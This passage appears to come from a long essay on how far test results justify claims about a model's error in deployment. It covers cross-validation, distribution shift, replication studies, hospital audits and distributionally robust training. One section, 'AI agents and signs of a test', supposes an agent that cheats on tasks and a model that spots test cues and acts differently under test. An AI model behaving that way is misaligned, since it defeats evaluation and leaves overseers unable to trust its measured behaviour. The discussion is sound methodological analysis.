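*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) describes stability as an assumption behind many resampling methods, but Luo and Barber prove that assuming a moderate amount of it does not change the bound. With 4,000 training records, for example, the vendor could assume that dropping any one record changes whether the model is right for at most one patient in 2,000 on average, and the bound would stay the same. The procedure with the typing mistake easily satisfies this assumption, because dropping a record matters only if that record contains the mistake.

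Much stronger stability helps. If dropping a record changed the result for fewer than one patient in 1.6 million, a trained model's error would differ from the procedure's average error by at most half a point on average. The vendor could then test one model and apply the result to the procedure. But the vendor would have to derive this stability from how the procedure works, because Luo and Barber report an earlier theorem showing that black-box tests also have limited power to establish stability.

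These results are compatible with the consistency theorems. If one record in 78,000 contains the mistake, a hospital with millions of records will have many that do, and cross-validation will reveal the resulting errors. Luo and Barber's bound instead fixes the amount of data first, so the mistake can be rare enough not to appear in it. How much this should worry the vendor depends on the code. An engineer who can verify that the program discards impossible heart rates has ruled out one such failure, which no black-box test could have done.

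### Judging before or after the sample is drawn

Dominitz and Manski object to the usual practice of evaluating a method after its training sample is drawn (*ex post*), because the test score then concerns only that sample. They want methods evaluated before the sample is drawn (*ex ante*).

The objection does not apply to a claim about f, because f is the only model the clinic will use. The interval from the held-out test already allows for the other *test* samples that the hospital might have drawn. Evidence about f should also outweigh the procedure's average error. If a procedure averages 3% error but the model it produced errs on 9% of 2,000 new patients, the average is no reason to install that model.

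The objection holds when one model's score is used to support a claim about the procedure. f's 3.4% is a single result from a process that could have produced 2.9% or 6.3%. The objection is only partly right about K-fold cross-validation. Dominitz and Manski describe the method as scoring subsets of one sample without considering repeated draws, but its score can be a good estimate of the average over such draws. They acknowledge that Bates and colleagues have given the method a frequentist interpretation. The objection is still right about uncertainty, because five models trained on overlapping records provide little information about how much the results vary from one sample to another.

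Dominitz and Manski's method avoids Luo and Barber's limit because it simulates training samples and can generate as many as it needs. But if none of the assumed populations includes the typing mistake, the calculated error will look acceptable even for the procedure that the mistake ruins.

The vendor can avoid much of this difficulty by holding back enough cases at each of the fifty hospitals and testing each new model before installing it. That replaces one claim about the procedure with fifty claims about trained models, which ordinary tests can support. But if the vendor promises an error rate when it signs the contracts, before any of the models exist, that promise has to rest on cross-validation and on assumptions about how the procedure behaves.

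## Justifying the step from test data to deployment

Even if the vendor tests each new model at the hospital that will use it, the test patients come before the patients who will depend on the model. The hospital has the same problem with f. The interval of 2.3% to 3.8% for f's error rate describes the population that supplied the 2,000 test cases, so the hospital needs a reason to expect that f will err about as often on next winter's patients.

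*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) collects cases where such an expectation failed or was likely to. One model diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly using irrelevant details, such as hooks at the edges of the images. Another graded photographs of the retina as well as certified eye doctors did, but could not grade many of the pictures that clinics in Thailand took in poor light. A model can also change the population it serves, which researchers call *performativity*. For instance, patients at the clinic might learn that the words "chest pain" get them seen sooner.

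Freiesleben and Grote argue that calling a model robust means little until someone states what should stay stable, under which changes, and how much variation is acceptable. For example, the hospital could claim that f's error rate stays at or below 5% while the share of patients over 70 varies between 5% and 15%, which it can at least begin to check.

### Correcting for a new mix of patients

Suppose that a further test of f covers 1,800 patients under 70 and 200 older ones. f errs on 36 of the younger patients (2%) and 40 of the older ones (20%). A nursing home then opens next door, and the share of older patients rises from 10% to 40%. If f's error rate within each age group stays the same, the hospital can calculate the new overall rate without any new verdicts:

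before: 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 20% = 3.8%

after: 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 20% = 9.2%

If the two error rates stay the same, f meets the 5% limit only when older patients make up at most a sixth of all patients.

The general method weights each test case by the probability of its input in deployment divided by its probability in the test. Here each older patient counts four times and each younger one two thirds of a time. The estimate becomes less precise because it now depends mostly on 200 people. The 95% interval runs from about 3.0% to 4.7% before the change and from about 6.9% to 11.5% after it. The method also needs test cases of every kind that occurs in deployment. If the test included no children, no weighting can show how f performs on them.

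The assumption that error rates within each group stay the same matters more than the arithmetic. People from a nursing home may be frailer than the older patients who used to walk in. If f errs on 35% of the older group after the change, its overall error rate is 15.2%. The hospital could group patients by frailty as well as age, but each group would then contain fewer test cases, and the error rates within groups might still change.

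### What unlabelled records cannot confirm

The hospital can use the desk entries to count how many of its patients are now over 70. But the entries don't include the physicians' verdicts, so the hospital generally can't use them to determine whether f's error rates have changed, even if it has a large number of entries.

Take a simpler classifier, which marks a patient urgent whenever the oxygen level is low. The hospital tests it on 1,000 patients:

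| | Low oxygen | Normal oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 70 | 30 |
| Not urgent | 30 | 870 |

The classifier errs on 60 patients, or 6%. Some months later, 40% of arriving patients have low oxygen, up from 10%. Perhaps other clinics have started to refer such patients, and the chance of being urgent at each oxygen level has not changed. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. Another possibility is *label shift*, where an epidemic has brought in more urgent patients, but urgent patients have low oxygen as often as before.

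| What has stayed the same | Urgent share now | Error rate now |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being urgent, given the oxygen level | 30% | 14% |
| Chance of low oxygen, given whether the patient is urgent | 55% | 18% |

The desk entries are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not help the hospital choose between 14% and 18%. If the hospital can't rule out other kinds of change, the true figure could lie well outside that range.

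*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of this kind and proves a general result. Suppose someone knows the tested population completely and knows how often each input occurs in deployment. They can work out the error rate of an arbitrary classifier only if their assumptions leave a single possible relation between inputs and correct answers. If two relations remain possible, some classifier has a different error rate under each. Therefore, no method of estimating error from unlabelled data works for every kind of shift.

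It is also not enough to assume that something stays stable without knowing what. Suppose heart rate and oxygen level each identify urgent patients perfectly in the test data, and the hospital knows that one of them will keep doing so, but not which one. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes a geometric version of this case, in which no amount of labelled test data and unlabelled deployment data shows which of the two to use. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar result for programs that may report several answers. Without deployment labels, such a program can remain reliable under both possibilities only by reporting more answers than it needs under one of them.

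Practical methods rely on an assumption that may not hold. Garg and colleagues propose one for models that output a confidence score. If a model errs on 3.8% of test cases, their method finds the confidence level that 3.8% of test cases fall below. It then predicts that the error rate in deployment will equal the share of new cases below that level. Across many image and language data sets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But if a new virus made mild coughs dangerous, the method would miss the resulting errors, because the model would stay just as confident about patients with mild coughs.

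*ODP-Bench* (2025) provides 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted data sets for comparing ten such methods. One of them estimates accuracy from how often separately trained models agree. Its theory requires that the models' confidence match their accuracy, but the two differed greatly on two shifted sets that *ODP-Bench* examined. The method still ranked the models well on both sets, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98, and the higher correlation was on the set with the larger mismatch. These results are encouraging, but they also mean that nobody can use the theory to predict when the method will stop working.

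Unlabelled records are still worth watching, because a sudden change in the desk entries is a good reason to suspect that the old test no longer applies. The lack of a change is much weaker evidence that the test is still valid.

### Repeating a famous test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether image classifiers perform as well on new cases from the same source as the old ones. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of photographs. They drew pictures from the original sources, choosing ones from a similar period for ImageNet, and gave the labellers the original instructions.

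On new test images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet models and by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 models. The best ImageNet model scored 82.9% on the original test images (95% interval 82.5% to 83.2%) and 72.2% on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts:

- chance in the choice of new test cases
- the effect of developers having adapted their models to the old test cases
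- a real difference between the two distributions

With 10,000 new pictures, chance could shift accuracy by only about one percentage point either way. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, but they should have lost the most if adaptation were the main cause, since their developers had the longest time to tune them to the old pictures. On ImageNet, each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. The remaining explanation is a difference between the distributions. Recht and colleagues recovered the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate pictures, so small choices in how people selected the images were probably responsible.

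The ranking of the models hardly changed, so a developer could have used the old test to choose a model well. But a model with a 17% error rate on the old test would have had a 28% error rate on the new one.

### How well test accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern under larger changes. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on ordinary test cases against its accuracy on shifted ones. Some of the shifted data came from WILDS, a benchmark of changes that occur in practice. In one WILDS task, models classify satellite images from later years than the training images and are scored by their accuracy in the region where they do worst. In another, they identify animals in photographs from cameras at new locations.

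The points often fell close to a straight line when plotted on a suitable scale. The line accounted for 98% of the variation among 162 models for the satellite images. For the animal photographs, it accounted for 88% among models first trained on ImageNet, but only 54% among the others.

Accuracy on ordinary test cases did not reliably predict accuracy at a new hospital in Camelyon17, a medical task in which models detect tumours in images of lymph-node tissue. The images come from several hospitals, which stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on ordinary test cases, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 95%.

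Later work found cases where models with better test scores do *worse* after the shift. Teney and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report such cases on Camelyon17 and on four of five other data sets. One cause is a shortcut like the space above the shoulders in the Covid X-rays. A model that relies on it more scores better where the shortcut works and worse where it doesn't. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data together with irrelevant input features can also reverse the link between test scores and performance after the shift.

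How often this happens in practice depends on which shifts researchers study. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks leave out the changes that would expose a shortcut. If they are right, the straight lines partly result from the choice of benchmarks. They recommend using data from before and after natural upheavals, such as a pandemic.

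An average over a whole benchmark can also hide a subset of the data on which models with higher ordinary test accuracy do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 1,800 models that sort chest X-rays into those with and without a medical finding. Across 71,433 images from a hospital system that the models had not trained on, the correlation between ordinary test accuracy and accuracy on the new images was 0.86. The researchers then searched for a subset on which the correlation was negative, and found one of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, where it was −0.60. For a collection of pictures in different artistic styles, the largest subset with a clear negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

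The researchers picked these images for the reversal, so they could have found a pattern in noise. They checked the result on models that had played no part in the search, and random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. Conditions of the lining of the lungs were also more frequent among the chosen X-rays. No hospital receives exactly those 55,000 patients, so the result shows that a reversal is possible in a large group but not how common it is. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the published abstract that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of pooling, where the preprint had "is often an artifact".

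Even a perfect line would not give the clinic an error rate. Drawing the line requires labelled cases from the new population, and a hospital that has those cases can test f on them directly.

### Treating whole populations as the sample

The vendor wants to know how its models will perform at hospitals in general, including ones that have not yet signed a contract. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) address this kind of question by treating whole populations, which they call domains, much as conformal prediction treats patients. Their basic assumption is that domains are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect the new domain to differ from the others in any particular direction.

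Suppose the vendor tests f on 200 patients at each of 19 hospitals. If a twentieth hospital is exchangeable with them, the chance that f has its worst result there is at most 1 in 20, ignoring ties. The highest of the 19 observed error rates is therefore a 95% upper limit on the error rate in a similar test at the twentieth. Testing thousands more patients at a single hospital could not provide this limit, because it would not show how much hospitals differ.

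Andrews and colleagues extend the argument to procedures that train in one domain and predict in another. They collected 44 samples of people who had stated what guaranteed payment they considered as good as a given gamble. They compared two economic theories of such choices with two general-purpose "black-box" algorithms, one of them a random forest. When training and test data came from the same sample, each algorithm beat both theories by a small margin in 38 of the 44 samples. The error of prospect theory, the better of the two theories, averaged 1.06 times that of the random forest.

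The order changed when they trained on one sample and predicted another. They took the middle 90% of the errors over all pairs of samples, which gives an interval with an 86% guarantee for a new exchangeable sample. The guarantee falls from 90% to 90% × 43/45 because the collection doesn't include the new sample's own errors. The intervals overlapped, but their upper ends were about twice as high for the algorithms as for the theories.

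The algorithms' difficulty was more with new gambles than with new people. When Andrews and colleagues used only 30 national samples that had answered nearly the same 28 questions, the difference in raw error between the algorithms and the theories disappeared. The difference grew when they treated each gamble as a separate domain. The theories describe how a person's answers to different gambles are related, so they can extrapolate, whereas an algorithm may do well on familiar gambles by memorizing the usual answer. The result shows that two models with nearly equal test scores can have very different risks on unfamiliar inputs. It is no reason to distrust flexible methods everywhere, since training on three samples instead of one also narrowed the gap.

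Exchangeability is doubtful when somebody has chosen the domains. Andrews and colleagues mention energy-saving experiments whose sites differed systematically from later ones. Similarly, a vendor's first 19 customers may all be large teaching hospitals, and the twentieth a rural clinic. The researchers therefore let the analyst state how much more or less common each kind of domain may be among targets than among test sites. If that factor is at most 3 in either direction, the 86% guarantee drops to 73% and the interval widens. The analyst has to assume this limit, because it can't be estimated from the data. In this application, the choice didn't affect the comparison between prospect theory and the random forest, since prospect theory had the lower worst-case upper limit for every value of the factor.

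### Records from hospitals

The software company Epic supplies many American hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an *AUC* of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alarm threshold they examined, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, including 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis.

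A difference in the share of patients with sepsis could not by itself explain the lower AUC, because AUC compares a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't. The kinds of patient and the definition of sepsis may have differed. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. That is a fair point about the alarm threshold, but changing the threshold does not change the AUC.

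Later audits suggest that no single figure would have been right. Patrick Lyons and colleagues reported in 2023 that the model's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, again at Michigan, examined the timing of the scores for about 77,000 patients. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole stay, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that the doctors were already worried. A test that includes those signs provides little evidence about whether the model can warn doctors before they become worried.

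The denominator of a published rate matters as much as the rate. In the Thai eye clinics, the system rejected about 21% of the 1,838 images from its first six months, so an accuracy figure for graded images would leave out roughly one image in five. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, gave some of its clinicians a tool based on an OpenAI language model. Robert Korom and colleagues reported in 2025 that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits, but the error rates come from the 5,666 that outside physicians reviewed. Because the rates are for clinicians working with the tool, a clinic could not use them to justify letting the model decide alone.

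### AI agents and signs of a test

For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the choice of test scenarios can greatly affect the result. Suppose a developer runs an agent the same number of times in each of 25 scenarios, and the agent cheats on its task in 4% of all runs.

The agent might cheat 4% of the time in every scenario, or it might cheat every time in one and never in the other 24. In the second case, a company whose work resembles the one bad scenario would see a rate close to 100%. The 4% average does not estimate the rate a company will see unless the developer drew the scenarios at random from that company's own tasks. With separate results for each scenario, the company could reweight them as the hospital did with its age groups, provided the 25 scenarios include the kinds of work it does.

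The inference from test results to deployment is even weaker if the model can detect signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company name or an unusually easy chance to cheat. Its behaviour may depend on those signs, which are mostly absent in deployment. The test and deployment inputs may therefore hardly overlap, and reweighting the test data can't correct for kinds of input that the test never included. A larger test of the same kind would only measure behaviour under test conditions more precisely. Developers can make tests more realistic or examine records of real use, but neither approach shows how the model behaves in situations it has not yet encountered.

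### What philosophers say could warrant the step

Philosophers have asked what justifies relying on a model whose workings nobody can follow. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) defends *computational reliabilism*, the view that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if it comes from a reliable system, meaning one whose outputs are right most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from the algorithm's technical performance, scientific practice in building and using it, and the social processes through which experts come to accept it.

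Durán's main example shows why a test score isn't enough to establish that a system is reliable. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people, and measured an accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, and they took this as evidence that the first result was not due to overfitting. Durán replies that a false theory can predict well, as Ptolemy's astronomy did, and that developers can reach a high score by choosing suitable data and settings. The random-label check can't settle the matter, because it would give the same result if the network had learned differences between the two sets of photographs that were unrelated to crime.

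These indicators are useful to a hospital. A record of good results at similar clinics makes it more plausible that error rates within each age group will carry over, and an expert may notice that a new desk form has changed what an entry means. But "most of the time" again doesn't specify which cases count, and a list of good practices doesn't provide an error rate. Grote and colleagues also point out that relying on experts and established use assumes the field has settled standards. Machine learning tends to unsettle such standards, for example on how much a judge should rely on a risk score.

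Another proposal is to test models as regulators test drugs. The philosopher Alex London observed in 2019 that doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing how they work, and rely on randomised trials instead. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, reject the inference that trials must work for models because models are opaque too. They argue that medicine learned to get reliable results from trials despite this opacity, not because of it. They think the analogy is better used to suggest a research strategy, which researchers must then show works for AI.

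A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening indicates what the strategy can achieve. It randomly assigned women to have their scans read by two radiologists or by radiologists with an AI system. Early results for about 80,000 women showed similar detection rates and much less work for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that, among about 106,000 women, screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it.

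Random assignment makes the trial strong evidence about that way of working in that programme. A hospital in another country would still need a reason to expect the same result, as it would with a drug. Models raise a further difficulty because a developer may update them every month, whereas a tablet stays the same after approval.

Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, argue that evidence from tests and past deployments can't justify a claim of reliability without circularity. A test result carries over only if deployment resembles the test. Even if past deployments resembled their tests, relying on this assumes that future deployments will too, which is what needs to be justified. Assuming independent sampling or exchangeability doesn't avoid the problem, because these are also assumptions about unseen cases.

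They conclude that only *optimality* can be justified. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they propose to combine several prediction methods, giving more weight to those that have done better so far. With m methods and n rounds of prediction, the combination's success rate falls short of the best single method's by at most

1.78 × √(ln m / n),

whatever the environment does. This requires a suitable loss, such as squared error. With two programs that output probabilities and 10,000 patients, the shortfall is at most 1.5 percentage points.

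The bound is valuable because it needs no assumption about how patients change, but it limits only regret, which can be low even when the error rate is high. If an epidemic makes both programs useless, their combination can have low regret and still be useless, so the hospital can't use the bound to support its 5% limit. The circularity argument applies to every belief about the future. It shows that a claim of reliability depends on an assumption, but not that all such assumptions are equally doubtful. A hospital whose mix of patients has been steady for years has better grounds for its assumption than a vendor entering a new country.

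### Checking verdicts after release

Schurz's method requires the correct answer after every prediction. The clinic could not obtain that for every patient, but it can check a sample. Each month it would draw patients at random from everyone f has assessed and have physicians judge them from the whole file, without seeing what f recommended. The sample has to include patients whom f marked "not urgent", because physicians who reviewed only flagged patients would never find a heart attack that f had missed.

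Suppose the hospital checks 200 patients a month and investigates whenever f errs on 14 or more. While the true error rate stays at 3.8%, this rule causes a false alarm in about 2% of months, or once every four years. If the rate has jumped to 9.2%, the hospital has an 89% chance of noticing in the first month. A rise to 5.5%, which is also above the limit, would trigger an investigation in only 21% of months, so the hospital should also add up the results over longer periods.

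Collecting enough labels takes longer when a group is rare. Han and colleagues calculate how many labelled deployment cases a program needs so that its reported answers include the correct one for at least 95% of patients in each class. To be 95% sure of this for both urgent and non-urgent patients, their method needs at least 86 of each. With fewer from one class, it has to include that class in every patient's answer, which is safe but unhelpful. At a clinic where 5% of patients are urgent, finding 86 of them takes about 1,720 random checks, or nearly nine months at 200 a month. Halving the margin of error on the program's thresholds takes about four times as many labels, and Han and colleagues prove that no method with fixed numbers of labels per class can do substantially better in the worst case.

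Using f can also distort the verdicts. If nurses treat a flagged patient at once and the patient recovers, the case may later look non-urgent in the file, and a correct warning then counts as a false alarm. The hospital can reduce this problem by asking physicians to judge how urgent the case was on arrival, or by having a nurse assess some patients before anyone sees f's output.

Monitoring shortens the step from past to future cases, because the latest results may be a month old instead of a year old. It can't prevent the errors that reveal a change. If the clinic sees 3,000 patients a month, f makes about 114 errors a month at the old rate and 276 at the new one. Before installing f, the hospital should therefore decide who may switch it off and how nurses will sort patients without it.

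## Making a claim about a limited set of distributions

Monthly checks reveal a change only after f has made extra errors. Before installing f, the hospital may want a claim about future changes that doesn't promise a low error rate in every population. It can do this by limiting the worst-case claim to a stated neighbourhood, B, of distributions around the clinic's own distribution P.

A developer can also use such a set in training. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) applies the minimax criterion to B by choosing the model whose highest risk over B is lowest. Ordinary training is the special case in which B contains only the distribution of the training records. Researchers usually build B from subpopulations above a minimum size, from all distributions within some distance of P, or from mixtures of named groups.

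### Subpopulations above a minimum size

In the test that covered two age groups, f erred on 76 of 2,000 patients, or 3.8%. Suppose the hospital wants a claim about every subpopulation that makes up at least a tenth of its patients, whatever the members have in common. If a subpopulation has a share a of all patients and an error rate e, its errors affect a × e of all patients, which can't be more than 3.8%. So

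e ≤ 3.8%/a,

which is 38% for a tenth of the patients. Without further assumptions, the hospital can't lower this bound. The 76 patients whom f got wrong and any 124 others make up a tenth of the test sample, and f errs on 38% of them. The same bound applies after any shift in which no kind of patient becomes more than ten times as common.

| Smallest subpopulation covered | Highest possible error rate |
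|---|---|
| All patients | 3.8% |
| 76% of patients | 5% |
| 50% | 7.6% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 7.6% | 50% |
| 3.8% or less | 100% |

The hospital can therefore promise its 5% limit only for subpopulations that contain at least 76% of its patients. As the minimum size falls, B grows and the claim becomes weaker. Below 7.6%, f's worst case is worse than that of a coin toss, which errs on half of any subpopulation. At 3.8%, a subpopulation can consist entirely of patients whom f misclassifies, so the bound is 100%, which holds for any classifier.

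### Robust training that returns the ordinary classifier

Every figure in the table is the overall error rate divided by a minimum size, so the table contains no information about f beyond the 3.8%. At a minimum size of 10%, f has a bound of 38%, and a classifier with an overall error rate of 4.5% has a bound of 45%. Of two fixed classifiers, the one with fewer errors overall has the lower bound whatever minimum size the hospital chooses, until both bounds reach 100%. Robust training over these subpopulations would therefore select the same classifier as ordinary training.

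In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved that this also holds for a large family of distance balls. Such a ball contains every distribution Q whose probabilities differ from P's by no more than a set amount, called the radius. One measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q/P) under Q. With a radius of 0.5, which Hu and colleagues used in their experiments, f's error rate could rise from 3.8% to about 34%. With a radius of about 3.3, it could reach 100%.

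In the proof, an opponent can change the weight of each case separately and gives more weight to the cases that the classifier gets wrong. Under 0/1 loss, all errors count the same, so only their total share matters, which is the ordinary error rate.

Developers train with smoother losses because the 0/1 loss is hard to minimise directly. Hu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the classifier, robust training with common smooth losses still leads to a classifier that is optimal for the training distribution. With limited data, robust training is equivalent to ordinary training with a loss that rises more steeply for bad mistakes, which makes the resulting classifier more sensitive to outliers, such as records with a wrong verdict.

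Their solution is to limit the opponent to changing the weights of whole groups. In one experiment, linear classifiers predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The table shows the classifiers' error rates on the original population and in the worst case when the share of high earners could change within a ball of radius 0.5.

| Training method | Original population | Worst case |
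|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3% | 30.4% |
| Robust, each case reweighted separately | 15.4% | 30.4% |
| Robust, whole groups reweighted | 18.7% | 19.1% |

Reweighting whole groups lowered the worst-case error rate in 11 of 12 such comparisons. In the twelfth, which used satellite images, the worst-case error rate stayed at about 40% while the ordinary error rate rose from 25% to 32%.

A different kind of set can also lead back to a standard method. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (Farnia and Tse, 2016) considers all distributions that share certain averages with the data. Suppose the hospital predicts waiting times with a linear formula and measures squared error. The formula's risk depends only on the distribution of the inputs, the average squared waiting time and the average product of each input with the waiting time. If every distribution in B matches the data on all three,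 the formula has the same risk throughout B. B also contains a distribution under which the least-squares formula is the best possible prediction. The least-squares formula is therefore minimax, by the same argument as for the estimate of the urgent share. Since anyone who fits a line by least squares can truthfully call it distributionally robust, the term means little without a statement of which distributions the set contains.

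### Named groups

For named groups, B contains every mixture of the groups' distributions. A mixture's error rate is a weighted average of the groups' error rates, so the highest error rate in B is that of the worst group. In the test, f erred on 2% of patients under 70 and 20% of older ones. If those rates are exact and stay the same, f's error rate can't exceed 20% for any mix of ages. The older group is a tenth of the patients, but the bound is far below 38% because the hospital has specified which tenth.

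However, the test sample included only 200 older patients, and the 95% interval for their error rate runs from about 15% to 26%. The hospital should therefore claim the upper end of that interval, 26%.

*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) points out that this approach treats each group as a fixed distribution, so it misses changes within a group, such as the arrival of frailer older patients from the nursing home.

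Finer groups would each have less data. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had this problem in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, which used records of 212,140 hospital patients. About 2% of the 8,189 Black patients, or roughly 160 people, died in hospital, and only a quarter of the records were used for testing. For the model that predicted these deaths, the AUC interval was 0.77 to 0.87 for Black patients and 0.79 to 0.82 for white patients. Splitting each group further by age and sex would have made the intervals even wider.

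### Results of group-robust training

Group DRO trains a model to minimise its loss on the group where that loss is highest. Researchers have tried it with many kinds of groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), for instance, applies it to a language model's training prompts, grouped by difficulty.

Pfohl and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training on five tasks, such as predicting death in hospital, using three databases of patient records. They also tried training a separate model for each group, training on equal numbers from each group, and choosing settings by the worst group's results. With few exceptions, none of these methods did better than ordinary training on all the records, whether for the whole population, for each group or for the worst group. When the groups were age bands, group DRO made the predictions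 of death in hospital worse, especially for younger patients.

One difficulty is deciding which group is worst. In that study, a group's average loss mostly followed its death rate, which was 4.1% for patients aged 75 or over and 0.6% for those aged 30 to 45. A high loss may therefore mean only that a group's outcomes are hard to predict. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, instead minimise the highest *excess loss*, a form of regret equal to a group's loss minus the lowest loss that the type of model used can achieve for that group. If the best possible error rates at the clinic were 19% for older patients and 0.5% for younger ones, f could improve by only 1 percentage point among the older patients but by 1.5 among the younger.

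The lowest achievable loss has to be estimated, which is difficult for small groups. In one experiment by Konti and colleagues, a Swiss hospital had 123 patients. The first estimate of its lowest achievable loss was 0.237, but a correction for uncertainty reduced it to 0.027, which made the hospital appear to have much more room for improvement. When each hospital could use only its own separate set of measurements, their method had a worst excess loss of 0.219, compared with 0.178 to 0.201 for the other methods. They consider the unreliable estimates a likely reason.

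The same study compared group DRO with ordinary training, using only the measurements that all groups had in common. Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 65.0% to 66.5% in a survey of American adults and from 64.4% to 65.9% among heart patients at four hospitals. For the heart patients, a separate model for each hospital that used everything recorded there reached 74.8%, so the extra measurements improved accuracy far more than the robust objective did. In the survey, separate models did worse than either method, at 60.8%.

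Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) report much larger gains in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. They started from TabPFN, a model pretrained on many artificial tables, and adjusted 0.016% of its parameters with group DRO. They formed the groups by clustering similar training cases instead of using real group labels. Across five standard data sets, worst-group accuracy rose from an average of 47.9% to 72.6%.

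The groups in their evaluation combined an attribute with the correct answer, for example unmarried people with high incomes. This affects how to interpret the gain, because a model can do better on such groups by giving the rarer answer more often. If the clinic's patients were grouped by the correct answer alone, the worst-group error rate would be 30% for f, its rate for urgent patients, and 15% for the cautious classifier. Group DRO would therefore favour the cautious classifier, although it makes about four times as many errors as f among the clinic's actual patients.

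Kim and colleagues also report that their adaptation lowered accuracy in the worst group from 77.0% to 70.9% on income data from Massachusetts. Accuracy fell too when a model adapted to Massachusetts data predicted incomes in Michigan. The adaptation raised worst-group accuracy by 8 to 10 points on data from Arizona and Michigan, where the unadapted model's worst-group accuracy was much lower than in Massachusetts.

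This pattern suggests why the results are mixed. Group DRO helps most when ordinary training has neglected a small group, often because it relied on a shortcut that works for the majority. Kim and colleagues simulated such a case, with two groups making up 90% of the training data, and the unadapted model was about 31% accurate on its worst group. If the ordinary model is already close to the best achievable for every group, the robust objective can only reduce one group's errors by increasing another's. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that, because their data sets were large, they may have missed benefits that would appear with extreme imbalance.

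Those are also the conditions in which group DRO is hardest to apply. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it and several other corrections on image classifiers, with little data and a very strong shortcut. Few real projects have group labels, and the automatic tool they used to find groups had trouble with small ones. The validation sets also contained too few minority cases for them to choose settings reliably. They cite several independent comparisons in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the specialised methods.

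The test matters more to the hospital than the training method, because the claim about mixtures holds if f's error rate on new patients is low enough in each group, no matter how the developer trained f. If the error rate in a group is too high, Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting more records from that group or measuring something that makes its outcomes easier to predict.

### Answers that stay the same when the input changes slightly

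A set B can also allow the inputs to change. The clerk may misread a heart rate by a few beats, or someone may alter an X-ray in a way nobody can see. A *certificate* of stability for a patient is a proof that no change to the patient's inputs, up to a given size, would alter the model's answer.

A classifier that marks everybody urgent passes this test perfectly, because no change to the desk entry alters its answer. Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues make this point about constant functions in *Reliable learning in challenging environments* and propose a stronger guarantee. Their procedure reports an answer with a distance. The answer is guaranteed to be correct if the input has changed by less than that distance and at least one of the procedure's candidate rules is always right.

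Suppose physicians mark a patient urgent exactly when the heart rate is at least t, for some unknown t. In the records, the fastest heart rate of a non-urgent patient is 110 and the slowest of an urgent one is 118, so t is between 111 and 118. A new patient with a recorded rate of 130 is urgent under all of these thresholds, and still would be if the reading were 12 beats too high, because the true rate would be 118. The procedure can therefore report "urgent" and guarantee that label for any error of up to 12 beats. A rule that gives every patient the same label can't have such a guarantee, because it is already wrong about somebody in the records.

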